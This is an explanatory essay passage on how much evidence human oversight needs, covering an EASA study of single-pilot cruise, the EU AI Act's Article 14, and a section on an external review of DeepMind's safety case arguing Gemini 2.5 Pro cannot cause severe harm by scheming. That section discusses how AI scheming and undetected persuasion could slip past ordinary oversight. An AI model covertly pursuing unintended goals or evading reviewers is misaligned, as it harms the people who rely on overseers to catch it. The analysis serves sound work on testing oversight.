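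Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with new evidence, offer a partial compromise because experts must state how much the earlier evidence should count. Suppose an expert panel counts it as equal to 20 clean trials. In a simple model, the panel is then already about 64% sure that supervisors fail on no more than 1 demand in 20, and the company needs 39 more clean trials, instead of 59, to reach 95%. A reviewer who counts the earlier evidence as only 5 trials can ask for 54, and both sides can see exactly where they disagree.

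The right standard of evidence depends largely on how the claim is worded. The shuttle company has put a number in its claim and can stage faults cheaply, so it should support that number with trials. A nuclear plant may only need to show that crews can use a new control room safely and that the trials found no serious design faults. Structured judgement can support that conclusion, provided the plant does not later use it as a precise probability in a risk calculation.

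### One pilot in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) faced a version of this problem when aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. The aim was for these flights to be as safe as today's flights with two pilots in the cockpit, so the manufacturers had to support a comparison with an already high standard of safety.

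EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined published research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking (sleep inertia). The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and failures. The plan was for one pilot to fly alone for up to 150 minutes.

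In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just had to cut short a period with one pilot resting. This result gives the proposal little support. The resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, although awake for less than three minutes, so the experiment did not test how one pilot copes with a fire while the other is still asleep elsewhere. It also had few participants. If ten crews all succeeded, for example, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, so finding no difference between two small groups is weak evidence that they are equally safe.

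Other results counted against the proposal. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. Most participants struggled to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping. Rutten and colleagues cite research showing that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, though their own experiment found no effect on crew performance.

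The timing problem is clearest in a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, people typically remain capable of useful action for 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The researchers could not say whether this is feasible.

The pilot at the controls might also become ill. In an older simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. If a cabin crew member checked on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be at least seven and a half minutes, and a brief visit might miss the subtler signs. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as another pilot does.

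The plan also had a basic feasibility problem. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, less than the 150 minutes each was due to spend alone at the controls. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand over to a colleague who had just woken up.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that such flights would be more dangerous. The manufacturers had not provided details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. This was a reason to withhold approval, because the manufacturers had to show that the new arrangement was as safe as the old. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead.

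### Oversight that nobody had described

An AI company can rely on human supervisors without stating a recovery claim. In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model from 2025, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that people working under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans to do so.

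Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that DeepMind had assumed this oversight would work. The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it, how quickly they had to act or how they would do so. ONR looks for much the same details in a claim about human action. Without them, nobody could compare the time required with the time available.

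DeepMind described its evidence for this step as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, and they thought the comparison was weak. An AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more work than people can check. Many copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

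Barrett and colleagues also offered examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers had defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a company may be better at catching sabotage. But both errors got through without anyone trying to hide them, so an AI system might not need exceptional stealth to get a similar change approved.

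DeepMind had listed several of these doubts itself, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it only as research. A research paper can leave its assumptions about oversight untested if it identifies them clearly. The gap is more serious if a company uses the same argument to justify deployment, because it then needs to test those assumptions, for example by planting harmful changes in the model's work and measuring how many the human supervisors stop in time.

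### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. How far each measure goes depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

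The requirement does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, it takes effect in two stages:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Those in the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Those covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as AI safety components in lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

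Article 14 does not explicitly require proof that oversight works in practice. It sets no maximum failure rate for the people overseeing a system, nor does it require trials in which they must catch real or staged faults. Other parts of the Act come closer. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A strict regulator could also argue that providers must test the people overseeing a system to show that they can do so "effectively". But a provider could plausibly try to comply with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, which would show at most that oversight is feasible.

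Technical standards could settle how much evidence providers need. The European Union cited delays in preparing those standards as one reason for amending the Act, so there may still be time to include timed trials with the people who will supervise the systems.
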